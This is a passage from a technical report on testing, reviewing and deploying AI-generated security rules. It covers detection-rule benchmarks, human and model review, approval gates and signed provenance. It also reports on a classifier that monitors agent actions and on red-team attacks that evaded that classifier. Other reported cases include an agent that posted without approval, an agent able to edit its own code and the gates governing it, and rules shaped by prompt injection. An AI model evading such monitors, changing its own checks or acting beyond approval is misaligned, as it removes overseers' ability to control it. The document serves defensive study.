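Hadi, Yasmin and Shoker (2026), in *GenTI*, rely partly on comparing texts. They trained a small language model on about 200,000 existing detection rules. Given an analyst's request and samples of an attack, the model writes a rule for Suricata or for Snort, a similar intrusion detection system. The researchers combine four measures into one score:

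```
score = 0.2 × (does the rule load?)
      + 0.3 × (share of fields identical to an expert's rule)
      + 0.2 × (agreement on the attack techniques involved)
      + 0.3 × (results when the rule runs on recorded traffic)
```

GenTI scored 89.4%, against 80.4% for GPT-4o, the best of the general models tested, all of which are now old. Only 30% of the score depends on whether the rule detects anything. Comparing the rule's fields with those of an expert's rule can be particularly misleading. If seven fields were compared and only the search text was wrong, the rule would be 86% similar to the expert's but would miss the attack.

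On recorded traffic, the detection rate for attacks absent from the training rules rose from about 45% before the specialised training to 87.4% after it, while the false positive rate fell from 8.5% to 2.3%. Elsewhere the paper gives 88.4% for the same kind of attack, and it also gives two different figures for known attacks (98.2% and 94.2%). A false positive rate of 2.3% would still be too high for a rule that blocks traffic. If the rate applied to single requests, a website with a million harmless requests a day would block 23,000 of them.

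*RuleAutoPilot* counts GenTI among the systems scored by text similarity or by a judging model instead of by running the rules. Hadi and colleagues describe running GenTI's rules in both Snort and Suricata, so the criticism applies to only half of GenTI's score.

Even when every rule is run, a single score can be misleading. *RuleAutoPilot* compared its system with Claude Code, a general coding agent, on 200 of the malware recordings, using the same model (Claude Opus 5) for both. The F1 scores were close, at 0.656 and 0.623. But Claude Code's rules flagged about 11 times as many connections as the expert rules did, compared with about 1.5 times as many for the specialised system's rules, so analysts using Claude Code's rules would have far more alerts to handle.

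| Evaluation | Task | Did the researchers run the rules? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Web rules from vulnerability templates | Yes, on production traffic, except rules that inspect request bodies | 67% fewer false positives with the judge, on fifty vulnerabilities |
| *RuleAutoPilot* | Suricata rules from malware traffic | Yes, all of them | F1 of 0.539 against expert rules, on 1,296 recordings |
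| Bertiger and colleagues | Email rules from one malicious email each | Yes, on about 45,000 emails | 740 malicious emails found, against 3,345 for human rules |
| Hadi and colleagues | Snort and Suricata rules from an analyst's request | Yes, but half of the score compares the rule with a reference | 89.4% on a combined score |

These results cannot be ranked against each other because the four evaluations used different tasks and counted different things as errors. None of the evaluations let an attacker respond to the tests.

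### Access policies and firewall rules

An access policy has no attack sample to replay, so its tests have to come from a statement of who should have access. A generator that misreads this statement when writing the policy can easily repeat the mistake in the tests.

*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes a system that turns English sentences into policies for Open Policy Agent, a widely used program that decides whether to allow a request. A language model first breaks each sentence into parts, such as the person, action, resource and any condition. The system then uses these parts to write both the policy and its tests. The researchers count a policy as correct if it compiles, passes a style check, allows a request that it should allow and refuses one that it should refuse.

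By this measure, the system produced correct policies for 50.3% of 372 statements, compared with 15.3% for the same model with a single simple prompt. Much of the gap arose because the simple prompt produced a policy for only 77 of the statements. On those 77, the system was correct on 90.9% and the simple prompt on 74.0%.

Suppose the sentence is "Nurses may view the records of patients assigned to them", and the model drops the last three words. The resulting policy lets every nurse view every record. The two tests check that a nurse can view a record and that a visitor cannot. The policy compiles, has good style, and passes both tests.

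The system adjusts its tests to fit the policy. If the policy contains a condition that the test request does not meet, a program adds the missing value to the request. This repairs tests in which the model omitted a detail. But if the model had wrongly added a condition that the nurse must work in cardiology, the program would place the nurse in the test in cardiology, and the test would pass even though the policy locks out every nurse in the hospital who works elsewhere.

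Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy partly make up for this with two checks that compare the policy with the original sentence. One requires the policy to compare the owner with the user if the sentence contains wording such as "their own records". The other requires a condition on the status if the sentence contains words such as "pending". With these checks, all 14 policies of these two kinds had the condition they needed, compared with 7 of 14 from the simple prompt. The checks could still miss a phrase that nobody anticipated, perhaps "assigned to them".

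For five of eight sentences that forbid something, the simple prompt produced a policy that refuses access by default but has no rule that forbids it. Such a policy compiles and passes the style check. It probably also works at first, but if somebody later adds a rule that grants the access, nothing in the policy overrides that rule.

A firewall pipeline can have several checks and still stop very little. In the prototype that Taghiyev and Aslanbayli (2025), in *Natural Language Interface for Firewall Configuration*, describe, a language model converts an administrator's request into a structured record, and an ordinary program turns the record into commands for a Palo Alto Networks firewall. The prototype has four checks:

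| Check | What it looks for | Can it stop the change? |
|---|---|---|
| General check | Empty address lists, invalid ports, duplicate names | No, it only warns |
| Vendor check | Settings that do not suit this make of firewall | No, it only warns |
| Safety Gate | Rules that let any source reach any destination, and rules without zones, addresses or a protocol | Yes |
| Simulation with Batfish, a network analysis program | Commands that do not parse, references to objects that do not exist | No, it only reports |

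A rule that lets the guest Wi-Fi reach the payroll database would pass the Safety Gate, since it names a source, a destination, their zones and a protocol. The simulation would find nothing wrong either, because it checks whether the payroll database exists in the network model, not who can reach it. The researchers regard reachability checks as a simple extension and leave them for later work. For a company that wants to let a generator write firewall rules, a reachability check would be the most valuable test. The company could list the connections that must never be possible and check every candidate against the list.

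The prototype never applies the commands itself, so the warnings reach a person before anything changes, but with many candidates a day, people would probably stop reading them. Turning some of the warnings into refusals has little downside, since an administrator never wants a reference to an object that does not exist.

The researchers wrote test cases by hand, each with an expected record and expected commands, and the output matched both exactly in about 85% of cases. This test is strict, and it does not depend on the generator because people wrote the answers. However, it requires a known answer, so it can measure a generator but cannot be used to approve or reject output for new requests. The researchers did not test any of the rules on a real firewall.

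### Scanners and generated code

Many teams check generated code with a scanner that searches the source text for known weaknesses. Kadir (2026), in *EduPluginBench*, ran the scanner Semgrep with a general PHP ruleset on 16 vulnerable versions of Moodle, an open-source learning platform, and it flagged none of them. The flaws were published ones in Moodle's core code rather than in AI-generated plug-ins, so the result is about the scanner, not the quality of generated code. With 16 cases, the real detection rate could be as high as about 19%.

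Five of the fixes for these flaws added a check that a request came from the user's own session, and four added a permission check. The vulnerable code contained nothing obviously dangerous, but it lacked a line that Moodle's developers know to include. A scanner with general rules cannot detect this omission because its rules don't cover Moodle's requirements. Generated security code could easily have the same kind of gap, such as a login function that otherwise works but never checks whether the account has been suspended.

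Kadir also planted 1,440 defects in small plug-ins whose requirements he had written down precisely. Conventional tests, including security scanners and a check of the software libraries, caught 25.3% of them. They found every security flaw and bad library, but none of the defects in six other categories, such as privacy and permissions. When Kadir added checks based on the written requirements, the tests caught all 1,440 defects and rejected none of 120 clean plug-ins.

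The perfect result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the defects and the checks came from the same requirements. Kadir acknowledges this and treats the Moodle test as the independent evidence. Scanners found all 174 planted security flaws but none of the 16 real ones in Moodle. The two tests used different languages and rules, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the planted flaws were probably much easier to find.

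The benchmark could not show how well these checks work on unedited AI-generated code. Two language models wrote 600 plug-ins, and all of them failed the first and simplest stage. One model left out required entries, and the other wrapped its answers in formatting that the test program did not accept. Kadir allowed no corrections, so the result reflected the models' unedited output, but no plug-in reached the later stages. A development team would send such errors back to the generator, which could probably fix the formatting at once.

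### Tests that share the candidate's mistake

A test adds little if it goes wrong in the same cases as the candidate. This can happen when one model writes the test and the candidate, as with RuleForge's ten requests, or when both depend on the same faulty description, as CrowdStrike's rules and validator did.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that 10 of every 100 rules are bad and that a test misses a fifth of the bad ones at random, so two get through. If five of the ten are bad because the generator modeled the attack incorrectly, and the test contains the same error, the test misses all five plus a fifth of the others, so six get through. More tests of the same kind would catch the rule missed at random, but not the five that result from the shared error.

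The simplest remedy is to have a separate language model or a person write the tests, as Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy propose. Garg and colleagues suggest a judge from another model family. A second model costs little to run. It should work from the original description without access to the candidate, or it may write tests that confirm whatever the candidate does. Two models can still make the same mistake, particularly if the description is ambiguous or an attacker wrote it. A person who knows the product is more likely to notice the problem, but writing tests leaves that person less time to review finished rules.

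An ordinary program can produce variants of a known attack. For path traversal, it can replace dots with `%2e` and slashes with `%2f` in every combination and test the rule against each result. This takes seconds and would have exposed the weakness of the original "../" rule. The program produces only the variants an engineer has described, and some may no longer work as attacks, so a rule that ignores those is not necessarily wrong. Bertiger and colleagues plan to test with automatically generated variants, but for now they estimate how easy a rule is to evade from the kinds of condition it contains.

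A team can also keep some attack samples away from the generator. *RuleAutoPilot* tested each rule on other samples from the same malware family and reported an F1 of 0.67, against 0.75 for the expert rules, so most of the generated rules matched more than the recording they were generated from. The failure reports have to leave out the hidden samples, because otherwise the generator can adjust its rule to them over several attempts. The main drawback is that the generator has less to learn from. A newly announced flaw may have only one public exploit, which leaves no samples to hold back.

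Running the exploit against a vulnerable copy of the program is the most reliable way to label an attack. But this can take hours for a single flaw, because an engineer has to obtain that copy, install it on an isolated machine and get the exploit to run. Commercial products may also need a licence or special hardware. The effort makes most sense for rules that will block traffic and for flaws that attackers are already using.

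Recorded production traffic is also independent of the generator, but it has to be stored, searched and labelled. If the recording includes request bodies, it will contain passwords and private documents, so the team has to protect it as carefully as the live system. If the bodies are left out, the team cannot use the recording to find a problem like the blocked stylesheet. Labels from reputation data take little effort to obtain, but their quality is uncertain. Sublime's experts instead labelled emails by hand.

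The tests also need testing. An engineer can add rules with known faults to the candidate store and count how many the tests reject. Invented faults tend to be ones the tests already cover, as in Kadir's benchmark. Rules that have caused problems in the past are better, since at least one of them, the slow pattern that took down Cloudflare in 2019, had already passed somebody's tests.

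## Review and approval

Automated tests can only compare a candidate with attacks and harmless events that somebody chose in advance. A reviewer can also ask whether the report behind a rule is genuine, or whether the company still uses the product that the rule protects. Reviewers need time and information to answer these questions, and generating more candidates increases their workload without adding reviewers.

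### What a reviewer needs to see

A later version of the "../" rule might reach its reviewer with a summary like this, in which every detail is invented:

```
Change:    decodes %2e before matching "../"; new exception for /upload
Source:    generator 7, from one public advisory, read on 3 May
Tests:     matched 48 of 48 attacks and 0 of 20,000 harmless requests
Expected:  10 to 40 matches a day, none on /upload
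Undo:      restore release 311, takes about two minutes
```

The first line describes the difference from the previous version, because a reviewer who sees only the finished rule can easily overlook the exception. The exception also lets path traversal attacks through to the upload page, so the reviewer has to find out whether that page is safe without the rule. The source line shows that the rule is based on a single advisory. The expected number of matches can be compared with the number recorded in log-only mode. If the actual number is far higher, say 4,000 requests a day, somebody has misunderstood the rule, even if no customer has complained.

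The last line affects how careful the reviewer has to be. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to allow an AI agent to do, recommends that permission prompts show whether the user can undo an action. It also suggests stronger warnings or a second confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse.

Many approval prompts contain much less than this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of them the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports fall into both groups). People who had no trouble rarely file reports, so these numbers do not show how often approval fails. An uninformative prompt might ask about `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.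 The text of a rule is similarly uninformative if the reviewer doesn't also see a list of the requests it would have blocked.

### Separation of duties

Under separation of duties, nobody can both make a change and approve it. A generator should not approve its own rule, since whatever caused an error in the rule will probably also cause the generator to miss it. The person who wrote the prompt is not independent either, because they know what the rule was supposed to do and may assume that it does it. They should still check the rule first, because they are best placed to notice if it addresses the wrong problem, but a second person should decide whether to approve it.

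In repositories that require approvals, GitHub does not count an approval from the person who asked its coding agent, Copilot, for the change, so another reviewer has to approve it (GitHub, *Review output from Copilot*).

Since September 2026, GitHub has offered a setting, off by default, that counts Copilot's approval towards the number a pull request requires (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). If a team turns it on and requires only one approval, Copilot may be the only reviewer of a generated rule. A team that wants a person to decide has to require a second approval or name the people who must approve.

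Before the review, GitHub normally waits for a person's permission to run automatic jobs on Copilot's changes, because those jobs may have access to passwords and tokens. Administrators can turn off this requirement to get test results sooner (GitHub, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). For a repository of detection rules, this is reasonable only if the test jobs have no access to sensitive credentials.

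The US government's general requirements for changing computer systems are in NIST Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that federal agencies must use and many companies adopt. Three of its configuration-management controls apply directly:

| Control | What the organisation must do | What this means for a generated rule |
|---|---|---|
| CM-3, configuration change control | Decide which types of change need control, review each one for its effect on security and privacy, approve or reject it, record the decision and carry out only approved changes | Somebody with authority accepts or rejects the rule, and a record shows who and why |
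| CM-4, impact analysis | Analyse the possible effects of a change before making it | Test results and expected matches have to exist before approval |
| CM-5, access restrictions for change | Define and enforce who can make changes | The generator has no credential for the live configuration |

The controls apply to a change regardless of who or what wrote it. They do not always require two people to authorise it. An optional addition to CM-5 does, but NIST leaves it out of even its standard set for high-impact systems. CM-3 also lets the organisation choose which types of change to control, so a company could treat a file like Cloudflare's feature list as routine data that needs no review and still follow the text of the control.

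### Two disputed incidents

In March 2026 an engineer at Meta asked an in-house AI agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum. Futurism, relying on reports by The Information and The Verge, writes that the agent posted its answer without the engineer's approval. The answer was wrong, and another employee acted on it. For almost two hours, engineers without authorisation could see sensitive company and user data. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

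Press accounts of the incident and Meta's differ mainly over blame. The press described a rogue agent, while Meta's spokesperson blamed human error and told The Verge that nobody had mishandled user data. According to Meta, the agent had only answered a question, and the employee who replied to it knew it was a bot. If Meta is right that the agent changed nothing itself, restricting its credentials would not have prevented the exposure, because a person with the necessary access carried out its advice. Requiring a second person to approve changes to data access might have prevented it, but only if the rule covered changes people make by hand as well as those labelled as AI-generated.

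Accounts differ on how much AI contributed to outages at Amazon. IT Brew's *What to do about troubles with AI-generated code* reports that Amazon held an internal meeting about several outages, and that a briefing note seen by the Financial Times listed the use of generative AI among the "contributing factors". According to the note, best practices and safeguards for such use were not yet fully established. An Amazon spokesperson told IT Brew that only one of the outages was related to AI, that none involved AI-generated code and that AWS was not involved. Futurism reports that Amazon's leaders admitted AI-assisted changes were disrupting the retail business, and that Amazon's coding tool had caused at least two AWS outages the year before.

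The briefing note and the denial may both be accurate. An engineer who follows a model's advice or lets an agent run a command is using generative AI, even if no AI-written code reaches the live system. Outsiders can't tell which happened here. A company could answer the question in minutes if it recorded which generator contributed to each change and how, including changes that an engineer typed in by hand on a model's advice.

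### Do security experts trust generated rules?

In *Beyond the Syntax*, Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026) asked people who work with intrusion detection to judge rules written by a language model. They contacted 137 people and based their results on ten. Four of the ten had at least three years' experience with an intrusion detection system, and four had only one year. The group included two professors and a doctoral student, so it was not a typical security team.

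Each participant saw a Snort rule together with a plan of the network, its known vulnerabilities and any public exploits. Participants decided whether the rule was correct for that network, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and, if they rejected the rule, estimated the work needed to fix it. The rules came from DeepSeek-R1 70B, an open model from early 2025 that had performed best of 27 models in the researchers' own comparison. The researchers had already removed rules that contained obvious fabrications.

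The participants judged 37.5% of the rules correct. More than 70% of the time, they said they would not deploy a rule as it stood. One participant noticed that a program listened on port 2222, while the rule monitored port 22. Another found a rule whose message described an attack on remote logins, although its conditions were for detecting Windows file sharing. The most common complaint was that the rules were too general and would raise alerts on normal traffic. On average, the participants rated the effort of repairing a rejected rule at 4.25 out of 5. One wrote that an engineer would have to research the vulnerability from scratch before repairing the rule.

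The four most experienced participants rejected 11 of the 16 rules they judged (69%), compared with 62.5% for the whole group. Di Filippo and colleagues conclude from this that experience matters a great deal, but with so few people the difference could easily be chance. The results for different networks are also hard to interpret. Participants rejected 70% of the answers for the smallest network and accepted 60% for the last and most complex one, where they were less confident. The later rule may have been better, or the reviewers may have had too much information to check and given the rule the benefit of the doubt. Nobody ran the rules on attack traffic, so there was no independent result to compare the verdicts with.

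In this system, a program had checked that each rule would load in Snort, but no program had replayed an attack, so the participants were judging by eye what a test could have checked in seconds. One participant asked for each rule to be measured on recorded attacks, and another wanted an assessment of each rule's likely impact. The tests and summary described above would probably improve the acceptance rate, and so would a newer model.

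Participants rated their trust in a mode that suggests and deploys rules without a person at 2.0 out of 5 on average, and their agreement that a person must stay involved at 4.3. Most also thought that an expert who accepts a generated rule is mainly responsible if it misses an attack, which is a heavy responsibility for a reviewer who has a few minutes for each rule.

### How often reviewers miss a planted fault

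Some of the best data on approval concern a simpler decision, whether to let a coding agent run a command. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked its user for permission before running one. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone does not show that users were careless.

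Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers and told them they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it measured. Once in each session, an approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%). They refused about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier, a model that judges each action automatically, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

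Human reviewers stopped only six commands that the classifier missed. Together, they would have caught 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. The company was testing a feature of its own product, and the testers were not risking their own code. A security engineer who reviews a dozen firewall rules on a quiet morning is also in a different position from a programmer who has just clicked through 50 prompts. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor forecast for rule review, but the decline over a session should worry anyone who plans to give reviewers a long queue.

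Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. This suggests that people review more carefully when they are asked to make a few substantial decisions instead of many small ones, although they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. A generated rule is closer to a plan than to a single command, especially if the reviewer sees what it would have blocked.

A security team can measure its own reviewers in the same way. An engineer occasionally adds a rule with a known fault to the queue, and the release process blocks it even if a reviewer approves it. The share of these faulty rules that reviewers catch is more useful than their overall approval rate, since a 97% approval rate could result from excellent rules or inattentive reviewers.

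### What happened to review when output doubled

In June 2025, the technology chief of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests a month as in early 2025.

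| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number while its reviewers rose to only 1.5 times theirs, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and handled the rest of the increase by approving more of them without comment. An approval without a comment doesn't show whether the reviewer read the code carefully.

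The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but add that the measure misses defects nobody has found yet. It would be even weaker for detection rules, because a missed attack gives nobody a reason to reverse the rule.

This was one enthusiastic company with unlimited spending on AI tools, and the pull requests contained ordinary software. Findings from public projects are more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026)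 found that most open-source pull requests made jointly by people and AI closed without explicit review.

Findings also differ on how much work an AI-written change creates once someone reviews it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review. He et al. found no difference in the number of rounds, but the AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance.

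### A review queue in numbers

Suppose that c candidates reach the reviewers each working day, that a review takes m minutes, and that each of r reviewers has t minutes a day for the work. The team completes rt/m reviews a day, and the backlog changes by

```
c − rt/m   candidates a day
```

If 60 candidates arrive each day and each review takes 20 minutes, three reviewers with four hours each per day can complete 3 × 240 / 20 = 36 reviews, so the backlog grows by 24 candidates a day. After four working weeks, 480 candidates are waiting, and a new one at the end of the queue will wait more than 13 working days, by which time the attackers may have finished.

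Five reviewers could complete 60 reviews a day, but 60 new candidates a day need more than 60 reviews because the generator corrects and resubmits those that fail. If reviewers return one in three each time, the total is 90 reviews, or 30 hours of work a day, which takes eight people. If the company still has only three reviewers, they can keep up by spending eight minutes on each review instead of 20. He and colleagues observed roughly this adjustment, which happens without anyone deciding to lower the standard.

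### Ways to reduce the load, and what each gives up

The simplest response is to slow the generator down, as Amazon does by capping the number of flaws that RuleForge handles. The three reviewers in the example could take on 24 new candidates a day, which makes 36 reviews including repeats. The other 36 candidates never reach them, and the company goes without those rules. The program's choice of those 24 is a security decision, so someone should periodically check what it leaves out.

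Sorting candidates by risk lets the team keep more of the output. Suppose that 45 of the 60 candidates only raise alerts and apply to a single product, and the other 15 are rules that block traffic. If reviewers spend four minutes on each of the 45 and 20 minutes on each of the 15, the work takes eight hours, or 12 with repeats. Three reviewers can do exactly that much, with no time left to cover an absence.

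Rules in the fast group get a weaker check, and a malicious rule is most likely to turn up where the checks are weakest. The sorting should therefore depend on facts that a program can verify, such as a rule's action and the servers it covers, and never on the generator's description of the rule. A rule that replaces an older one also belongs in the slow group, even if it only raises alerts, because it can remove protection that already works.

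*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviewed ways of asking people to approve agents' actions. Only screening by risk was expected to cause little fatigue and provide good security, and the review found no product that used it. Anthropic's auto mode, which stops only actions that its classifier flags as risky, has since come close to this approach. Among the developers surveyed in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 25% used AI to decide which changes deserved their attention, and 13% used it to choose between pull requests.

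A second model can review almost any volume without getting tired, and in Anthropic's experiment it also did far better than people. But it may make the same mistakes as the generator, and an attacker who has studied it can look for rules that it accepts. Apollo Research, a UK company that tests AI systems, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions to find weaknesses in Anthropic's classifier. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it still missed 7% of the attacks, down from 12%. The attacks were chosen to be difficult, so 7% is not the failure rate in normal use, but a real attacker would also choose difficult ones.

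A team that relies on a model reviewer also loses some control over the standard for approval. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that the usual alternative to constant prompts in commercial agents was a model reviewer that users could adjust only a little or not at all. A model reviewer may not reduce people's workload either. *Level Up!* found no support for the idea that AI review removes the difficulties of high review volume. Developers also have to check the model's comments. Cause and effect are hard to separate, however, because teams that are already overloaded may be the ones that adopt AI review.

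A sensible arrangement for security rules lets a second model reject or return candidates but not approve them. This spares human reviewers from reading obviously bad rules, and the model's mistakes reduce coverage without letting anything harmful through. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. The case for removing human approval depends on limits that stay in force after release.

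### Gates for the AI system as a whole

A team also has to decide whether the generator itself is ready for use. De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun (2026), in *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations*, propose three gates for this decision, at which a review board examines written evidence. In their example, a model proposes searches of security logs, and a separate program called a broker checks each search before running it.

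| Gate | What passing it allows | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Trials without live data | The system's architecture, the limits on its data, the material for a threat model and a package that others can use to repeat the tests |
| 1 | A trial on limited real data, with analysts watching | Read-only credentials, a list of permitted sources, the broker's rules, trained analysts, monitoring and criteria for success |
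| 2 | Controlled use in production | Results of the trial, costs and delays, complete audit records, named people responsible, a process for changes and a signed acceptance of the remaining risk |

The board stops the process if the system has excessive privileges, is missing audit logs, fails a scan for exposed passwords, can write to the production system, has unstable costs or unresolved privacy concerns, or cannot be rolled back. For a rule generator, the ban on write access is the most useful item because it rules out any design in which the generator holds the firewall's password, however good the test results.

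Nobody has yet shown that the gates work in practice. De La Cruz and colleagues describe a design and a plan for evaluating it, and say that claims about production would need trials with real analysts. One of their targets for the first tests is that the broker must block every unsafe request the testers plant. The framework covers searches that only read data. It excludes the deployment of detection rules, which the researchers say needs separate governance because it can do more harm. A team can borrow the list of evidence and the stop conditions, but it has to add its own requirements for false positives, gradual release and review capacity.

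Passing Gate 2 provides little information about rules generated later, so each candidate still needs its own approval. The board should repeat its review when the team changes the model, the prompt or the sources, since any of these changes can affect every later rule.

### Tying an approval to one exact version

An approval gives no assurance if the rule can change afterwards without another review. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, guidance from an open-source security foundation, describes how a developer can add a faulty change after the review, or an attacker can wait for approval and insert dangerous code just before the merge. When an AI agent writes the rule, it can also respond to a final review comment by rewriting more of the rule than the reviewer asked for.

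The usual protection starts with a hash, a short number calculated from the contents of a file. Changing a single character gives a completely different hash, and with a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to produce two different files that share a hash. The approval record contains the hash of the version the reviewer saw. Before installing the rule, the release process recalculates the hash and rejects the file if the two hashes differ.

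The reviewer or the approval system signs the record with a private key, because a hash does not show who approved the file, and an attacker who can replace the rule may be able to replace the recorded hash too. The release process uses the matching public key to check that the record came from the right source and has not changed. The generator must not have access to the private key, or it can sign its own approvals.

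GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* describes two related settings for pull requests. One cancels old approvals when someone adds new commits, and the other requires approval of the latest change. With either setting on, an engineer can't build the merged version by hand and push it directly unless its contents exactly match the merge GitHub generates. Copilot's approvals lapse after new commits, as people's do.

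Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues apply the principle to an agent that rewrites its own program. In Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026), in *Ouroboros*, a change to the agent's code goes through these steps:

1. The agent prepares the change, and an ordinary program runs fixed checks on it.
2. The system calculates a fingerprint of the prepared change.
3. A panel of reviewing models examines that change and can block it.
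4. The system calculates the fingerprint again and accepts the change only if it is the same.

Any edit to the code after review, however small, cancels that review. A rollback restores a version that has already passed review, so it goes through a separate route that avoids waiting for a new review during an emergency. The fingerprint guarantees that the running code is the code the panel reviewed, but it does not improve the panel's judgement. The published results mostly measure how well the agent performs tasks rather than how well its controls resist an attack.

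Comparing hashes can fail for security rules because the release process often combines an approved rule with thousands of others and compiles them into one file. That file has a different hash from the rule, so the machine receiving it can't verify from the hash alone that it contains what the reviewer approved. The machine can also check the file's build provenance, a signed statement of what went into the file, which build system produced it and how.

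SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a public specification that grades such statements. Its first build level requires a statement to exist. The second requires a hosted build service to generate and sign it, and the third also requires the service to keep the signing key away from the build's own steps, so that a malicious script inside the build cannot forge the statement. in-toto, a related framework, covers the whole chain. The project owner signs a plan that lists the steps and who may perform each one, and every step then leaves a signed record of the hashes of its input and output files. A checker confirms that the build used the file the reviewer approved and produced the file now waiting to be installed.

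None of this shows that a rule is good. A rule that resulted from a prompt injection still gets a valid record naming the right generator. Signing the wrong file can also make people wrongly confident. In Cloudflare's 2025 outage, for example, a signature on the database query would still have been valid. The team has to sign the generated file and any separate list of addresses or settings that determines what the file does.

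### Who may change the gates

Someone who can't get a bad rule past a gate may be able to change the gate instead, so the tests, thresholds, list of approvers and public keys need at least as much protection as the rules. If they are in the same repository as the rules, a single pull request could contain a faulty rule and an edit to the test that would have caught it. The release process should run the tests as they were before the pull request, and any change to the tests should go to a different group of approvers.

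Ouroboros lets the owner choose how much of its own code the agent can change. In the most restricted mode, the agent cannot edit any of it. In the middle mode, it can edit ordinary code but not the files that govern it. In the most permissive mode, it can also propose changes to those files, subject to review. The spending limit and emergency stop are outside the agent's control in all modes. A rule generator should never have the most permissive mode, because the gain is small and a mistake would affect every later decision.

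The people an approval gate slows down should not have sole control of it. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had switched off its permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Those users mostly risked their own work, but an engineer who weakens the approval gate for a company firewall exposes everyone the firewall protects.

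On GitHub, someone with permission to dismiss reviews can clear a colleague's objection. GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* (2026) lets a team limit that permission to particular people, groups or programs. Neither the generator's account nor the account that runs the second model should have it. An administrator can still change the restriction, so the company always has to trust a few people. It can require two of them for any change to a gate, and send a record of every change to a system that neither can edit.

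## Log-only operation, gradual release and rollback

Approval determines which version of a rule may proceed to release, but live traffic contains requests that neither the tests nor the reviewer considered. The approved rule therefore runs first in log-only mode, then on a small share of machines, with an earlier version ready for rollback throughout.

### Log-only mode in three systems

Engineers can switch individual rules in Amazon's web firewall to count mode, Amazon's name for log-only mode. Some rules label the requests they match, and AWS notes that they still do so in count mode. A rule in count mode can still cause a block if another rule blocks requests with its label, so engineers should check for such dependencies first.

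Count mode also tends to produce more matches than normal operation, because a rule that only counts a request passes it on to the next rule, while a rule that blocks a request ends the evaluation. If a team tests ten overlapping rules at once, one request may appear in the log ten times.

Cisco's intrusion prevention software has a similar switch, but it applies to a whole set of rules. According to Cisco's *Drop Behavior in an Inline Deployment*, when an engineer turns dropping off, the system lets every packet through but still raises an event, marked "Would have dropped", for each one that a rule would have stopped. Using this switch to test one new rule would therefore stop the older rules in the set from blocking too. It can also affect Cisco's defence against malware in FTP file transfers, which needs dropping to be on. To test one generated rule, it is safer to set that rule to raise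 events only and leave dropping on.

Cisco's log can also be misleading. If file inspection has already blocked a packet, a later intrusion event for that packet is marked "Dropped", even though the intrusion rules were only logging. Cisco's *Firepower Data Path Troubleshooting* adds that if engineers suppress a rule's events, the system drops traffic without reporting it. A log-only trial of such a rule would presumably record no events either.

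A content security policy works in the visitor's browser. A website sends it along with a page to state where the page may load scripts, images and other material from, which makes it harder for an attacker to run hostile code there. The site can also send the policy in report-only form:

```
Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only: script-src 'self'; report-to trial
```

This example permits scripts only from the site's own server. When a script breaks the policy, the browser still loads it and sends a report to the endpoint named after `report-to`, as http.dev's *Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only* describes. The site's owner might learn from such a report that enforcing the policy would disable the payment form, which uses another company's script.

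MDN's web developer documentation page *Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only header* warns that a report-only policy without a reporting instruction has no effect. The owner would receive no reports and could easily mistake this for a clean result. An empty log is just as ambiguous in the other two systems, so every trial should begin with a harmless test event that the rule must match. If that event does not appear in the log, an empty log is not evidence of a clean result.

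Anyone can also send false browser reports, because the reports come from machines the owner does not control. A generator that loosened the policy whenever reports arrived could add an attacker's server to the permitted list.

### What log-only mode cannot show

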